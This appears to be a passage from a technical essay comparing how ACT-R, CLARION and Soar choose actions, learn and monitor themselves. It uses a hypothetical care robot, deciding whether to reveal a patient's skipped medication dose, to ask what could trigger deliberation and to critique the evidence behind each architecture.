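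Some evidence suggests that people's choices respond to value as the equation predicts. Rudin and Duek's handout describes an experiment by Myers and colleagues (1963) in which people repeatedly chose between two alternatives. Some received 10 cents for each correct choice and others received nothing, and the paid group chose the more probable alternative considerably more often. The ACT-R model fitted both groups well, with G set to 4.66 for the paid group and 2.86 for the unpaid group. With these values, the model predicts that people would choose an alternative that was right 70% of the time about 87% of the time if paid and 76% if unpaid. However, the modellers chose G to fit the data, so the result shows that the equation can describe an effect of stakes, but not that it can predict the effect's size.

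Anderson, Kushmerick and Lebiere (1993) studied a task with more steps, in which people chose moves on maps. They ran one experiment with fairly simple maps and another with several added complications. People's choices among moves correlated with the moves' expected value, and the way they settled on a move correlated with the model's satisficing process, which accepts an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. This supports the idea that people trade the quality of a choice against the effort of making it. It's much weaker evidence about when a machine should stop to think, because a correlation with expected value doesn't show that people paused at the right moments.

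### The current equation

Anderson and colleagues were still using PG − C in 2004. In an October 2009 post on a Python version of the architecture, terry (2009) called it the "old" rule and listed another as the new standard for ACT-R 6. The change probably came by 2007, since Gall and Frühwirth cite Anderson's book from that year when explaining how the new rule measures reward. ACT-R 6.0 still included the older method as an option, though Gall and Frühwirth couldn't get it to run.

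The current method gives each rule a single number, its utility, and updates it whenever the model receives a reward:

new U = old U + α(R − old U)

Here α is a learning rate, and R is the reward minus the time since ACT-R selected the rule. Suppose a rule has a utility of 5 and α is 0.2. If a reward of 10 arrives two seconds after ACT-R selects the rule, R is 8 and the utility rises to 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.6. ACT-R updates every rule that has fired since the previous reward in this way, and R is smaller for earlier rules because more time has passed.

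The two equations are closely related. If the modeller gives a reward of G for each success and 0 for each failure, a rule's average R is PG − C, and its utility moves towards that value. The care robot's deliberate rule would still overtake the quick one in utility when G is above 7.5.

Modellers have to write the rules that mark success and failure. If no rule marks a breach of confidence as a failure, the rule that caused it gets no penalty, and even shares in the next reward if one arrives soon enough. A good choice can also be penalised if its reward is slow to arrive. With time in seconds, a reward of 10 that arrives an hour after a decision counts as 10 − 3,600, so the robot would learn to avoid that choice. Moral consequences are often slow or invisible, so a builder shouldn't expect this kind of learning to teach the robot when deliberation is worthwhile. The equation is also not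 settled psychology. The course notes *Introduction to ACT R* list three learning methods that the architecture has used and comment that there is "no strong theory or evidence" for any particular one.

### Noise and near ties

Under either equation, the noise that ACT-R adds to each utility has a mean of 0 and follows a logistic distribution, which is close to the familiar bell curve. *Utility Learning* (2020), a set of notes on the ACT-R tutorial, gives the name of the parameter that controls it, :egs. A rule's chance of winning depends on how far it leads its rivals relative to the noise:

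probability of rule i = e^(Uᵢ/t) ÷ the sum of e^(Uⱼ/t) over all matching rules

Belavkin and Ritter (2003) relate t to the noise setting s by t² = 2s². If TELL has a utility of 5, KEEP SILENT has a utility of 4 and s is 0.5, then t is about 0.71 and ACT-R chooses TELL about 80% of the time. (This figure is an approximation. An exact calculation for two independent logistic noises gives 79%.) The settings t and s are easy to confuse. Anderson and colleagues report that a t of about 0.5 suits their simulations, which would make ACT-R choose TELL 88% of the time.

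A robot with these utilities tells the nurse about four times in five and otherwise keeps the secret, even when the patient and the drug are the same. It never treats the choice as difficult. If the utilities were equal, it would tell the nurse half the time and would still act within 50 milliseconds. Soar's designers refused to make indifference the architecture's default because they wanted to rule out this kind of arbitrary decision.

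Exact ties are a worse problem when noise is turned off. Gall and Frühwirth found that ACT-R's way of breaking them is undocumented, depends on the order of the rules in the source code and differs between versions 5.0 and 6.0. They tested several selection methods on rock, paper, scissors without noise. Against an opponent that always played rock, the model using PG − C started with three equal utilities and played rock because of the rule order. The draw changed no utilities, so the model kept playing rock and never tried paper, which would have won. An impasse at the first move would at least have given it a chance to look ahead.

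ACT-R includes noise partly to prevent this kind of trap and partly because people are inconsistent. Anderson and colleagues modelled an experiment in which people guessed which of two buttons would light up, when one of them lit up 90% of the time. The model had one rule for each button and learned to prefer the better one, but even with unlimited practice it would have chosen that button only 86% of the time. This inconsistency is an advantage in a model of people, but it would be a serious defect in a care robot, which would permanently choose the option it had learned was worse 14% of the time.

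### Belavkin and Ritter's objection to fixed noise

Belavkin and Ritter (2004), in *OPTIMIST*, object that standard ACT-R applies the same, unchanging amount of noise to every rule, so a rule that has succeeded a hundred times is as noisy as one the model has just acquired. They argue that ACT-R models therefore keep making mistakes after real learners have stopped. They also object to fixing G, the value of the goal, because that value can change with the environment or the agent's motivation.

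Their test case was an animal-learning experiment that Yerkes and Dodson published in 1908. Mice had to leave a box through the correct one of two doors and received an electric shock if they chose the wrong one. Each mouse had ten tries a day. The standard ACT-R model matched the mice's errors well for the first five days of training but made too many errors afterwards. Less noise in the model would have corrected the fit for the later days but worsened it for the earlier ones.

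Their alternative, OPTIMIST, replaces PG − C with an estimate of the effort each rule takes per success, which is the total effort divided by the number of successes. It then draws a random number from a range around each estimate and fires the rule with the lowest number. The range is wider for rules with higher estimates, and in one version it narrows as the model uses a rule more often. The model's choices therefore become steadier as a rule succeeds and more erratic if the rule starts to fail.

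On one of the mouse data sets, OPTIMIST raised R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, from .85 to .93. That is a fair improvement, but it comes from a single comparison, and an added parameter helped OPTIMIST fit the data. Belavkin and Ritter added it to preserve some of the noise because learning was sometimes too fast, and they used different values for the two data sets they show. They call their results early and recommend using OPTIMIST alongside the standard algorithm until there are more tests.

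OPTIMIST drops G from the formula, so it ignores how much is at stake. The mouse data can't show this drawback, but it matters to someone building a trigger. In the care robot's case, the expected time per success is 2 ÷ 0.9, or about 2.2 seconds, for the deliberate rule and 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.7 seconds, for the quick one, so the quick rule has the advantage whatever the stakes. Belavkin and Ritter noticed the general problem that a choice takes the same time whether the prize is $10 or $100, and they added rewards and penalties that change a rule's time estimate. Here, a penalty of more than 4.75 seconds for each failure would give the deliberate rule the advantage. A later version, which Gall and Frühwirth re-implemented, restores G and keeps the random time estimates, and it also avoided the endless draws at rock, paper, scissors.

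Belavkin and Ritter's idea that noise should reflect how little the agent knows about a rule is still useful, because inexperience is a good reason to deliberate. But OPTIMIST responds to inexperience by choosing more randomly. This helps a mouse explore two doors, whereas a care robot with little experience of handling confidences should slow down or call someone. To do that, it would need a rule that could detect its inexperience.

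### A failed retrieval

The closest thing to an impasse in ACT-R is a failed memory retrieval. When a rule requests a fact from declarative memory and the request fails, other rules can test for that failure.

Whether it fails depends on the activation of the stored item, a number that reflects how recently and how often the agent has used it and how well it fits the current context. Taatgen, Lebiere and Anderson, in *Modeling paradigms in ACT-R*, set out the equations. The part that depends on past use is

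B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + …)

where each t is the time since one past use and d, the rate of decay, is normally 0.5. ACT-R adds the contribution of the context and some noise, and it can retrieve the item only if the total is above a threshold, τ. When only one item matches the request, the probability of retrieving it is

1 ÷ (1 + e^((τ − A)/s))

where A is the activation before noise and s is typically about 0.25. An item exactly at the threshold has a 50% chance. Suppose the robot has met a fact about a drug once, a minute ago, and its activation is 1 above the threshold. The chance of retrieval is 98%. If the robot doesn't use the fact again, its activation falls by about 2 over the next hour, and the chance drops below 2%.

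The care robot could use this as a trigger with three rules:

- If a patient has skipped a dose and wants it kept secret, request a similar past case from memory.
- If memory has returned a case, do what was done then.
- If the retrieval has failed, make deliberation the current goal.

The third is the trigger, which ACT-R doesn't supply. Taatgen and colleagues' example model controls a simulated sugar factory. One rule requests a past day's figures, and another uses them. They show no rule for a failed request. If nothing in memory passed the threshold, the second rule couldn't match, and the model would have to repeat the request or use some other rule.

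Writing the third rule isn't enough either, because ACT-R must also select it over any other rule that matches. Suppose the robot has a general rule for reporting missed doses, which still matches after the retrieval fails. If that rule has a utility of 5 and the deliberation rule has a utility of 4, then with s at 0.5 the robot deliberates only about 20% of the time. In Soar, rules don't compete with an impasse once it has arisen. An ACT-R modeller can prevent the competition by adding a condition to the general rule so that it doesn't match after a failed retrieval, but must do this for every rule that might compete. Giving the deliberation rule a high utility is riskier, because learning may later lower it.

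The modeller then has to supply the deliberation itself, because ACT-R has no equivalent of a substate in which to imagine an outcome. Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) report in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* that modellers instead reserve particular slots in a memory item to mark a situation as hypothetical. Because there are only a few buffers, the agent also has to keep its intermediate results in declarative memory. A robot comparing TELL with ASK might store its forecast for TELL, work out the one for ASK, and then fail to retrieve the first.

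Another fault of retrieval failure as a trigger is that it responds to forgetting rather than to moral difficulty. A robot that handles skipped doses every day will always find a precedent, however badly it acted in the past. Many ACT-R models also allow partial matching, which lowers the activation of an imperfect match instead of excluding it. In one of Taatgen and colleagues' examples, a person asked for D + 3 retrieves the answer to B + 3. The care robot might likewise retrieve the case of a patient who had agreed that the nurse could know everything. This would be a silent case, because the retrieval would succeed and the deliberation rule wouldn't match.

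### What the rules cannot read

ACT-R does not allow a rule that starts deliberation whenever the two highest utilities are close together, although this would be the obvious remedy for near ties. Laird (2022) explains why in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*.

Laird distinguishes an agent's data, such as its goals and the facts in its buffers, from its metadata, the numbers that the architecture keeps about those data. The metadata include utilities, which determine which rule fires, and activations, which determine which memory is retrieved. In both ACT-R and Soar, they are behind what Laird calls a "wall", so no rule can test or change them. Both architectures do report the status of some of their own processing, such as "busy", "success" or "failure". ACT-R does this for memory, perception and movement but not for rule selection. In Soar, the substate signals that a selection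 has failed. This signal is Soar's only advantage here, since its rules can't test utilities either.

ACT-R agents can partly work around their rules' inability to read metadata such as activation. Laird mentions that an agent can time its own retrievals. Items with low activation take longer to arrive, so a slow retrieval suggests a weak memory. He also suggests letting rules read metadata but not change them. An agent could then use a retrieved memory's activation to judge how far to trust it, without interfering with the processes that calculate activation.

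Modellers can also avoid the problem by making the comparison in working memory, where rules can test it. One ACT-R model does this for a task in which people build a stick of a given length from three others. For a target of 125 and sticks of 15, 55 and 250, it can start with the 55 and add to it or start with the 250 and cut it down. According to *Utility Learning*, the model calculates how far each starting stick is from the target (70 and 125 here) and treats one as clearly better if it is at least 25 closer. A care robot could similarly record estimates of the harm from TELL and KEEP SILENT in its goal buffer, and a rule could start deliberation when the two are close. This is probably the best trigger for conflicts that a modeller can build in standard ACT-R, but it relies on accurate estimates and can't detect a kind of harm that the modeller left out.

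Laird, Lebiere and colleagues propose a more general solution based on the Common Model of Cognition, a summary of what architectures such as ACT-R and Soar have in common. They want to add a status report for every module, including the one that selects rules. The reports could include degrees of confidence as well as success and failure. In one of their imagined examples, an agent playing the word game Wordle thinks of "tripe". The reports show that the word is uncommon yet very familiar, so the agent concludes that it was probably an earlier answer and discards it. A signal that only reported failure could not have started this reflection, because the retrieval succeeded.

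The proposal is a framework illustrated with examples rather than tests. It leaves the agent free to ignore a report, so someone would still have to write or train the response. For ACT-R, the degrees of confidence would matter more than the report of failure. ACT-R's rule selection fails only when no rule matches, so a report of only success or failure would record the 80:20 choice between TELL and KEEP SILENT as a success.

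## Combining implicit and explicit judgment in CLARION

In ACT-R, a rule about keeping confidences has no effect if the system selects a competing rule. CLARION gives explicit rules a more reliable role because it uses them alongside its neural network at every step. How much this helps depends on what CLARION does when the network and the rules lead to different actions.

### Four subsystems with two levels each

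CLARION stands for Connectionist Learning with Adaptive Rule Induction ON-line. Sun has developed it since the 1990s as a theory of the human mind. It is built on the distinction between knowledge people can use but not easily explain and knowledge they can state. In *The CLARION Cognitive Architecture*, Sun, Helie and Wilson describe four subsystems, each containing both kinds of knowledge.

| Subsystem | What it does | Implicit level | Explicit level |
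|---|---|---|---|
| Action-centred | Chooses physical actions and mental steps | Networks that value actions | Rules that link a condition to an action |
| Non-action-centred | Stores general knowledge and draws inferences | Networks that associate one thing with another | Concepts and the rules that link them |
| Motivational | Gives the agent its reasons to act | Drives, such as hunger or the need to belong | Goals |
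| Metacognitive | Monitors and adjusts the other subsystems | Networks that set goals, parameters and so on | Rules, if there are any |

A builder can read the rules on the explicit level one by one. The individual units in the implicit level's networks usually have no meaning, so nobody can look up why a network gives an action a high value. Each concept on the explicit level is linked to its features on the implicit level. The concept of a particular table, for example, is linked to "large", "white" and "four legs", and activating the concept can activate the features, or the reverse.

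The non-action-centred subsystem does most of what one would call deliberation, but normally under the control of the action-centred subsystem. The agent therefore has to choose to reason, as in ACT-R, where a rule that starts deliberation has to be selected over rules that simply act.

### One action decision

The care robot's choice belongs to the action-centred subsystem. Wilson, Helie and Sun, in *The Action-Centered Subsystem*, set out its cycle in eight steps:

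1. Observe the current state.
2. Calculate a value for each action in the network and pick one at random, with better odds for higher values.
3. Find the actions that the matching rules recommend and pick one of them, again with an element of chance.
4. Choose between the two picks, or combine the values behind them.
5. Perform the action and observe the result, including any reward.
6. Adjust the network.
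7. Add, revise or delete rules.
8. Start again.

Suppose the network gives TELL a value of 0.8, ASK 0.4 and KEEP SILENT 0.2. The random pick in step 2 follows the same formula as ACT-R's choice of a rule, with the actions' values in place of utilities. A setting called the temperature, which corresponds to ACT-R's t, controls how random the pick is. The network picks TELL 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and 45% of the time at a temperature of 1.

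In step 3, CLARION can rank competing rules by their utility, which is a rule's benefit minus its scaled cost. The benefit is (1 + successes) ÷ (2 + successes + failures), so an untested rule starts at 0.5 and one with eight successes and two failures has 0.75. The cost is the time the rule takes to carry out relative to the average rule. In the care robot's case, the only matching rule recommends KEEP SILENT because the patient has asked for confidentiality, so the explicit level picks KEEP SILENT every time.

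This would probably be a fixed rule, CLARION's term for a rule that comes from outside or from prior knowledge. CLARION can also extract rules from the network's successful actions, or guess rules and test them.

The network usually learns its values through Q-learning, a standard method of learning from reward. After each action, the network moves that action's value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. With enough repetition, a consequence several steps away can affect the value of the original choice. As in ACT-R, a breach of confidence that brings no penalty won't lower the value of TELL.

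### Two ways to combine the levels

The simplest method, stochastic selection, is to draw one level by lot and use its pick. Wilson and colleagues' tutorial allows fixed odds, or odds that reflect how well each level has done:

probability of using the network = (β × success rate of the network) ÷ Φ

Here β is a weight, and Φ is the sum of weight times success rate for the network and every set of rules. The same formula gives the probability for each set of rules, using its weight and success rate. If the network has a success rate of 0.9, the fixed rules have 0.6 and the weights are equal, the robot uses the fixed rules 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 40% of the time.

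Sun, Merrill and Peterson (1998), in *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning*, used a weighted sum instead:

total = w₁ × v + w₂ × q

The rules give each action a value v of either 1 or 0, and q is the network's value. The weights w₁ and w₂ again reflect relative success, so here they would be 0.4 and 0.6. CLARION then picks an action at random as in step 2, using the totals instead of the network's values.

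The two methods produce noticeably different behaviour, even with the same network, rule and success rates. The percentages in the table are for a temperature of 0.1 and are rounded.

| Option | Network's value | Rule's value | Chance if a level is drawn by lot | Weighted sum | Chance with the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TELL | 0.8 | 0 | 59% | 0.48 | 39% |
| ASK | 0.4 | 0 | 1% | 0.24 | 4% |
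| KEEP SILENT | 0.2 | 1 | 40% | 0.52 | 58% |

The robot usually tells the nurse when it picks a level at random, but it usually keeps the secret when it uses the weighted sum. In the sum, the rule adds its full weight of 0.4 to KEEP SILENT, while the network's preference for TELL is worth only 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.36. TELL would win only if the network's value for it were more than two thirds of a point higher than its value for KEEP SILENT. A programmer might choose between these methods for technical reasons without noticing that the choice also determines whether the robot usually keeps a patient's secret.

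Neither method starts deliberation when the levels disagree. If the robot picks a level at random, it may treat identical cases differently, as an ACT-R robot can. If it uses the weighted sum, the totals don't show whether the levels disagreed. The robot would get the same totals if no rule applied and the network itself valued KEEP SILENT at about 0.87. By contrast, a Soar robot would reach an impasse if it had only TELL and KEEP SILENT to choose from and its rules made each better than the other.

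Raising the weight of the rules doesn't solve the problem. The robot would follow its fixed rules 99% of the time only if their weight were about 150 times the network's, and it would then follow bad rules as reliably as good ones. The success rate is also measured across the whole set of rules, so an untested rule about keeping confidences gets credit for the success of rules about fetching water.

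Rules can also block actions. Wilson and colleagues say negative conclusions at the explicit level can veto the network's recommendations, much as a prohibit preference removes an operator in Soar. This suits simple bans, but the robot still doesn't stop to consider whether a ban should apply.

In *The CLARION Cognitive Architecture*, Wilson, Lynch and colleagues describe two further methods. In bottom-up rectification, the explicit level uses its rules to correct the network's result. They expect rectification mainly in reasoning. In top-down guidance, the network takes the rules' result into account when it chooses, as in skilled performance. They note that in the simplest case both methods amount to a weighted sum, even though rectification sounds like the check that a moral agent needs.

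### Evidence from skill learning

There is some evidence that the combination resembles human learning. The Naval Research Laboratory developed a task in which people steer a simulated submarine through a minefield to a target, using gauges for fuel, bearing and distance, and sonar readings in seven directions. Sun and his co-authors used the task because people must make a sequence of quick decisions with limited information.

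Wilson, Lynch and colleagues summarise experiments that compared ten people with ten runs of the model. Some people had to do a second task at the same time, and others had to put their reasoning into words. The modellers represented the second task by making it harder for CLARION to learn rules, and verbalising by making it easier. Verbalising significantly improved the performance of both people and the model. The second task also significantly affected learning, and the size of that effect did not differ significantly between people and the model.

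This is a reasonable match, but with ten people and ten runs, a test could easily miss a real difference. The modellers also chose how each condition should change the rule-learning thresholds, so the experiment doesn't independently confirm that talking or distraction works this way in people. The results suggest that explicit rules can improve an intuitive skill when feedback is clear, as in a minefield, where a bad move soon becomes obvious. The experiment doesn't test whether an agent knows when to stop and reason.

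CLARION's broader record is disputed. Sun (2025), in *Enhancing Computational Cognitive Architectures with LLMs*, says it accounts for a wider range of psychological data than other existing architectures. The review *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026) says it has simulated fewer human behaviours and cognitive processes than ACT-R. Both could be true if they count different things, but a builder shouldn't assume that CLARION is the better-tested theory.

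### How drives and goals affect the choice

The network and many of the rules take the agent's current goal as an input, so part of a moral choice may be over before the robot compares any actions. In Wilson, Helie and Sun, in *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, the general formula for a drive is

drive strength = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline

The deficit is how much the agent lacks something or how sensitive it is to the need, and the stimulus is how relevant the situation is. For the drive to belong, they give a gain of 0.50 and a baseline of 0.20. With a deficit of 0.8 and a stimulus of 1, the drive's strength is 0.6. Other social drives on their list include fairness, honour, autonomy and nurturance.

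The metacognitive subsystem uses drives to select a goal. It scores each goal by multiplying each drive's strength by how well the goal serves that drive, then adding the results. Suppose the care robot's drive to nurture has strength 0.8 and its drive to belong has strength 0.6. If protecting the patient's health serves these drives at 0.9 and 0.2, that goal scores 0.84. If keeping the patient's trust serves them at 0.3 and 0.9, it scores 0.78.

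In this version of the tutorial, the robot pursues the goal with the highest score. *The CLARION Cognitive Architecture*, by Wilson, Sun and Lynch, instead describes choosing a goal at random, with higher-scoring goals more likely to be chosen. At a temperature of 0.1, the robot would pursue health about 65% of the time and trust about 35%. Either way, it pursues one goal at a time. Once it selects health, the network and the rules may both recommend TELL, in which case even a monitor comparing the two levels would find no conflict.

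Drives can also change how often the agent uses its rules. Wilson and colleagues' example is an experiment by Lambert and colleagues (2003), in which people saw a black or a white face and then had to identify an object as a gun or a tool. Some people expected their answers to become public. The simulation sets the chance of using the explicit level from the strength x of the drive for honour:

probability of using the rules = −0.38x² + 0.20x + 0.58

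The probability peaks at about 61% when the drive is fairly weak and drops towards 40% as the drive approaches its maximum of 1. People's answers were under deliberate control an estimated .60 to .61 of the time in private and .53 when they expected an audience; the model produced .60 and .52 to .53, respectively. A curve with three adjustable numbers can easily match two group averages, so this close fit is weak evidence for the exact formula.

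Social pressure plausibly makes people rely more on stereotypes, but a care robot that copied this would use its principles least when the pressure was greatest, which is the opposite of what its builder should want. The tutorial's general formula is also inconsistent with this effect, because it applies the same kind of curve to the chance of using the network, which would make strong drives increase the use of rules.

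### What the metacognitive subsystem can do

The metacognitive subsystem is the part of CLARION that could best serve as a trigger. Sun, Zhang and Mathews (2005), in *Modeling Meta-Cognition in a Cognitive Architecture*, explain that it has a monitoring buffer with information about how the action-centred and non-action-centred subsystems are performing and learning. The buffer covers both levels of each. It records the strengths of the leading conclusions and their relative strengths, where

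relative strength of a conclusion = its strength ÷ the total strength of all the competing conclusions

The subsystem can respond by changing the agent's goal, its reward signal or the information it attends to. It can also select methods of learning and reasoning, adjust parameters such as the temperature, switch the agent between implicit processing, explicit processing and a mixture of the two, or interrupt what the agent is doing. Sun and colleagues point out that an ACT-R model, by contrast, might calculate relative strengths but couldn't use the results.

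Wilson, Helie and Sun describe a simulation in which the metacognitive subsystem redirects an agent's reasoning. It models how people answer questions about things they have no direct memory of. One person, asked whether Henry Kissinger was 6 feet 6 inches tall, reasoned that he couldn't be, because they would have known. The simulated agent starts with the goal of ordinary inference. If the monitoring buffer shows uniformly low activation, the subsystem changes the goal to lack-of-knowledge inference. The agent then answers "no" if it has many rules that could have led to the conclusion, and gives no answer if it has none.

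So the metacognitive subsystem can trigger a different kind of reasoning when it detects a condition, but the modellers chose that condition and wrote the rules for what follows. The evidence is a few recorded answers that the model reproduces in kind, with no numerical measure of fit. The condition is met only when no answer is strong, like a failed retrieval in ACT-R, so strong support for both TELL and KEEP SILENT wouldn't meet it. The reasoning that follows could also be dangerous. A care robot with information on many drugs that are risky to skip, but none on this one, might conclude that missing it was safe.

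### The warmth ratings

Relative strength seems a better signal of moral conflict, because it drops when several conclusions compete. Sun, Zhang and Mathews used relative strength to explain a puzzling result by Metcalfe (1986). Metcalfe gave 134 students a story containing a puzzle. Every ten seconds, they rated how close they felt to the answer, from 0 for "cold" to 10 for certain.

Forty-three students found the right solution and 44 gave a wrong one. Just before answering, the successful students gave significantly lower warmth ratings than the students who were wrong, the opposite of what one would expect. The difference was also significant across the last two ratings, but not across the last three. Metcalfe's explanation was that students who thought of several plausible answers felt less certain than those who thought of only one, but were more likely to find the right answer because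 they could compare the candidates.

In the simulation, the non-action-centred subsystem searched for explanations, and the monitoring buffer recorded the strength of the leading one relative to the others. The agent reported a conclusion when this relative strength exceeded 0.5, and "warmth" was the same value. Some simulated students had only a few rules linking events in the story to possible answers, while others had more.

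| Average warmth | Correct solution | Incorrect solution |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last rating | 3.299 | 5.085 |
| Last rating | 3.327 | 5.241 |

The model reproduced the direction of the human result, and the difference was highly significant. But Sun and colleagues report no human averages to compare with these numbers, so we can't tell whether the size of the difference is right. Much of the result also follows from the set-up. If a simulated student has only one rule that applies, its conclusion has no competitors, so its relative strength has to be high. The simulation shows that Metcalfe's explanation can work as a mechanism, but it's weak evidence that people's minds contain that mechanism.

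Metcalfe's finding probably matters more than the simulation for someone building a trigger. A trigger that started deliberation whenever confidence was low would have picked out more of the students who were about to be right and missed more of those who were about to be wrong. Low confidence came from having considered alternatives, which is part of what deliberation is supposed to do. The care robot has the same problem if its knowledge suggests only TELL. TELL then has a relative strength of 1, and the robot seems completely certain because it has considered no alternatives.

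Relative strength also depends on where a builder measures it. In the earlier example, TELL accounts for 0.8 ÷ 1.4 = 57% of the total value in the network, and KEEP SILENT accounts for 100% on the explicit level. Both pass a threshold of 0.5, so a monitor that checked each level separately would not start deliberation, even though the levels favor different options. A monitor that checked the weighted sum would start it, because the leading option there has only 0.52 ÷ 1.24 = 42%.

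But if ASK isn't available, KEEP SILENT has 0.52 ÷ 1.00 = 52% and passes the threshold, even though the disagreement between TELL and KEEP SILENT hasn't changed. With two options, one always has more than half the total unless they are exactly equal, so a threshold of 0.5 would almost never start deliberation. A builder should compare the two levels' recommendations directly, or at least adjust the threshold to the number of options.

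### A separate module or a single process

Sun, Zhang and Mathews consider it a weakness that Soar has no separate module for reflection. They accept that rules in Soar or ACT-R can produce some metacognition, but argue that its range is limited and that neither architecture properly separates it from ordinary thinking.

They also discuss the objection that an architecture might explain metacognition more deeply if it used its ordinary mechanisms instead of a special module. They reply that leaving out the module gains little if the architecture can't reproduce most of what people do. That's a fair point about theories of the mind, although their paper doesn't test Soar or ACT-R on the warmth task.

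As a trigger for deliberation, CLARION's separate monitoring module has one clear advantage over Soar's impasse: it can in principle interrupt a choice that would have gone through without difficulty. It could detect that the network and a rule confidently recommend different actions. Soar can detect this only if a programmer has expressed both recommendations as preferences that clash.

Soar's trigger has the advantage of needing no training and no list of conditions. It works the first time any two options tie, even if those options are ways of deliberating. In CLARION, someone has to decide what the monitor should respond to, or train it to respond. Wilson and colleagues say that the implicit level mostly controls metacognition, because people regulate their thinking quickly and without effort. The decision to reflect would then usually come from another network, and a builder would have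 just as much trouble finding out why that network had failed to react to a patient's secret.

The monitor's timing also matters, because in the eight-step cycle the agent goes straight from choosing an action to performing it. A monitor that detected the disagreement after the robot acted in step 5 could help the robot learn, but it would be too late to keep the information from the nurse. The builder would have to make the robot wait for the monitor to check for disagreement before performing any action it couldn't undo.

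### Intuition as the default

The psychologist Jonathan Evans has proposed another way for implicit and explicit thinking to interact. In his default-intervention account, as Sun describes it, implicit processes produce a default response, which stands unless explicit processes intervene. Sun also mentions the idea, associated with Benjamin Libet's work, that the conscious mind can veto actions that began unconsciously. He says that CLARION has some essential algorithms for interaction between the levels but needs more, and that a new architecture should consider both ideas. His own proposal, which puts language models on the implicit level, still chooses between the levels at random when it selects an action.

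Default intervention would suit the care robot better than choosing between the levels at random. The network's judgment would govern ordinary choices, and the robot would keep a secret because it had reasoned about the case, not because the explicit level was selected by chance. But the account, as Sun summarises it, doesn't specify what triggers explicit reasoning. Without a trigger, the robot would have to examine every default explicitly and would save no effort, so the original problem of deciding when to deliberate remains.

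CLARION has the parts for a simple trigger for deliberation. Matching a rule takes much less computation than working out the consequences of each option, so the robot could check its rules at every step and act on the network's choice if they agreed with it or didn't apply. If they disagreed, the metacognitive subsystem could hold the action and set deliberation as the goal. This would catch the conflict when the network chose TELL but a rule called for KEEP SILENT. It would miss cases in which the robot had no relevant rule, or in which the rule and the network were wrong in the same way. Such shared errors are more likely with rules that CLARION has extracted from the network, because these tend to repeat its mistakes, so the comparison should use only rules from other sources.

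## Storing the result of deliberation so that it need not be repeated

Soar, ACT-R and CLARION can all store the result of a slow decision so that the agent can make it quickly next time. Without this, most of a care robot's deliberation about missed doses would be repetition. But storing a decision can also preserve a mistake, much as the rules that CLARION extracts from its network tend to repeat the network's mistakes. The three architectures differ in how often the agent must reach a decision before it becomes fast, and in how easily someone can find and remove it later.

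### How Soar forms a rule

Soar's learning mechanism, chunking, compiles the reasoning in a substate into a rule. When the substate produces a result, Soar finds the rule that created it and the facts which that rule matched. The facts that belong to the superstate become conditions of the new rule. Soar traces any facts that the substate produced back in the same way until only superstate facts remain. The result becomes the new rule's action. Soar's developers call the new rule a chunk, but the word means a memory item in ACT-R and a concept in CLARION.

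Suppose the care robot's patient has already refused permission, so only TELL and KEEP SILENT remain, and no rule compares them. Soar signals a tie. In the substate, one rule concludes that TELL would break a confidence, and another makes KEEP SILENT better than TELL for that reason. Soar then works backwards:

1. The result is the preference for KEEP SILENT. It depended on the two proposals and on the conclusion that TELL would break a confidence.
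2. The proposals belong to the superstate, so they become conditions. The conclusion came from the substate, so Soar traces it further.
3. The conclusion depended on two facts: the patient asked for secrecy about the missed dose, and TELL would reveal it to the nurse. Both belong to the superstate, so they become conditions too.

The learned rule makes KEEP SILENT better than TELL whenever both are available, the patient has asked for secrecy about a missed dose, and TELL would reveal the missed dose. The next time these conditions hold, the rule fires in the proposal phase, the decision procedure removes TELL, and Soar selects KEEP SILENT. Because there is no tie, Soar does not create a substate.

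According to Soar's *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, Soar builds the rule as soon as the result appears, rather than when the impasse ends. A substate that returns an early objection to TELL could therefore leave a permanent rule behind, even if its later reasoning pointed the other way. This is another reason to withhold preferences until the substate has evaluated every option. Soar's rule learning is off by default, so a builder must turn it on.

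### A faithful rule can store a wrong verdict

The learned rule doesn't mention the drug. If the first patient skipped a drug for which one missed dose does little harm, keeping silent may have been reasonable. But if the next patient skips a drug that is dangerous to miss, the same rule fires and the robot keeps silent without deliberating. Before the robot learned the rule, the second case would have caused a tie and given it a chance to consider the danger.

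Soar's learning mechanism is working as designed here. Newell and colleagues show the same process in the eight puzzle, where Soar evaluates sliding the 6 into its target place. The reasoning tests whether the tile will end up where it belongs but not which number is on it, so the learned rule gives the same score to any tile that moves into place. This generalisation is useful in the puzzle because the number makes no difference, but Soar has no means of detecting that a drug's identity matters.

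An early version of chunking included everything that the rules in a substate had matched, even on paths that led nowhere, which made the learned rules too specific. Tracing back from the result fixed this by leaving out facts that didn't contribute to it. If the robot looks up the drug's risk in the substate but the rule that creates the preference for silence doesn't depend on what it found, the learned rule won't include the risk.

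If the preference does depend on the risk, the learned rule may still not test for it when the risk comes from long-term memory. Laird, in his comparison of Soar and ACT-R, says that Soar traces a retrieved fact to the cue used to retrieve it. If the cue was the drug's name, the learned rule tests for that name and not for low risk. The robot won't apply the rule to other drugs, but it will keep applying it to this one even after pharmacists discover that missing a dose is dangerous. It would be better to record the current risk level in the superstate before deliberation starts and have the reasoning test it there. The learned rule would then require a low risk level and would stop matching if the recorded level changed.

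Mazin Assanie redesigned chunking for his 2022 dissertation, *Learning General and Correct Procedural Knowledge in a Cognitive Architecture*. According to Laird, the new method, explanation-based behavior summarization, ensures that each learned rule is "correct relative to the reasoning in the substate" and applies exactly as widely as that reasoning justifies. This guarantee is valuable because earlier versions could produce rules that the original reasoning didn't support. But it doesn't cover flaws in the reasoning itself, so if the reasoning left out the drug's risk, the learned rule will leave it out too.

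The same limit applies to explanation-based generalization, a related learning method that *Mapping Explanation-Based Generalization onto Soar* (Rosenbloom and Laird, 1986) compares with chunking. It forms a justified general concept from one example and a theory of why the example fits. One example is enough because the generalization comes mainly from the theory, so an error in the theory becomes an error in the concept. For the care robot, the theory consists of its rules about health and confidences, and people may disagree about whether those rules are right even when they have no obvious gaps.

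### Why Soar excludes decisions based on numeric preferences

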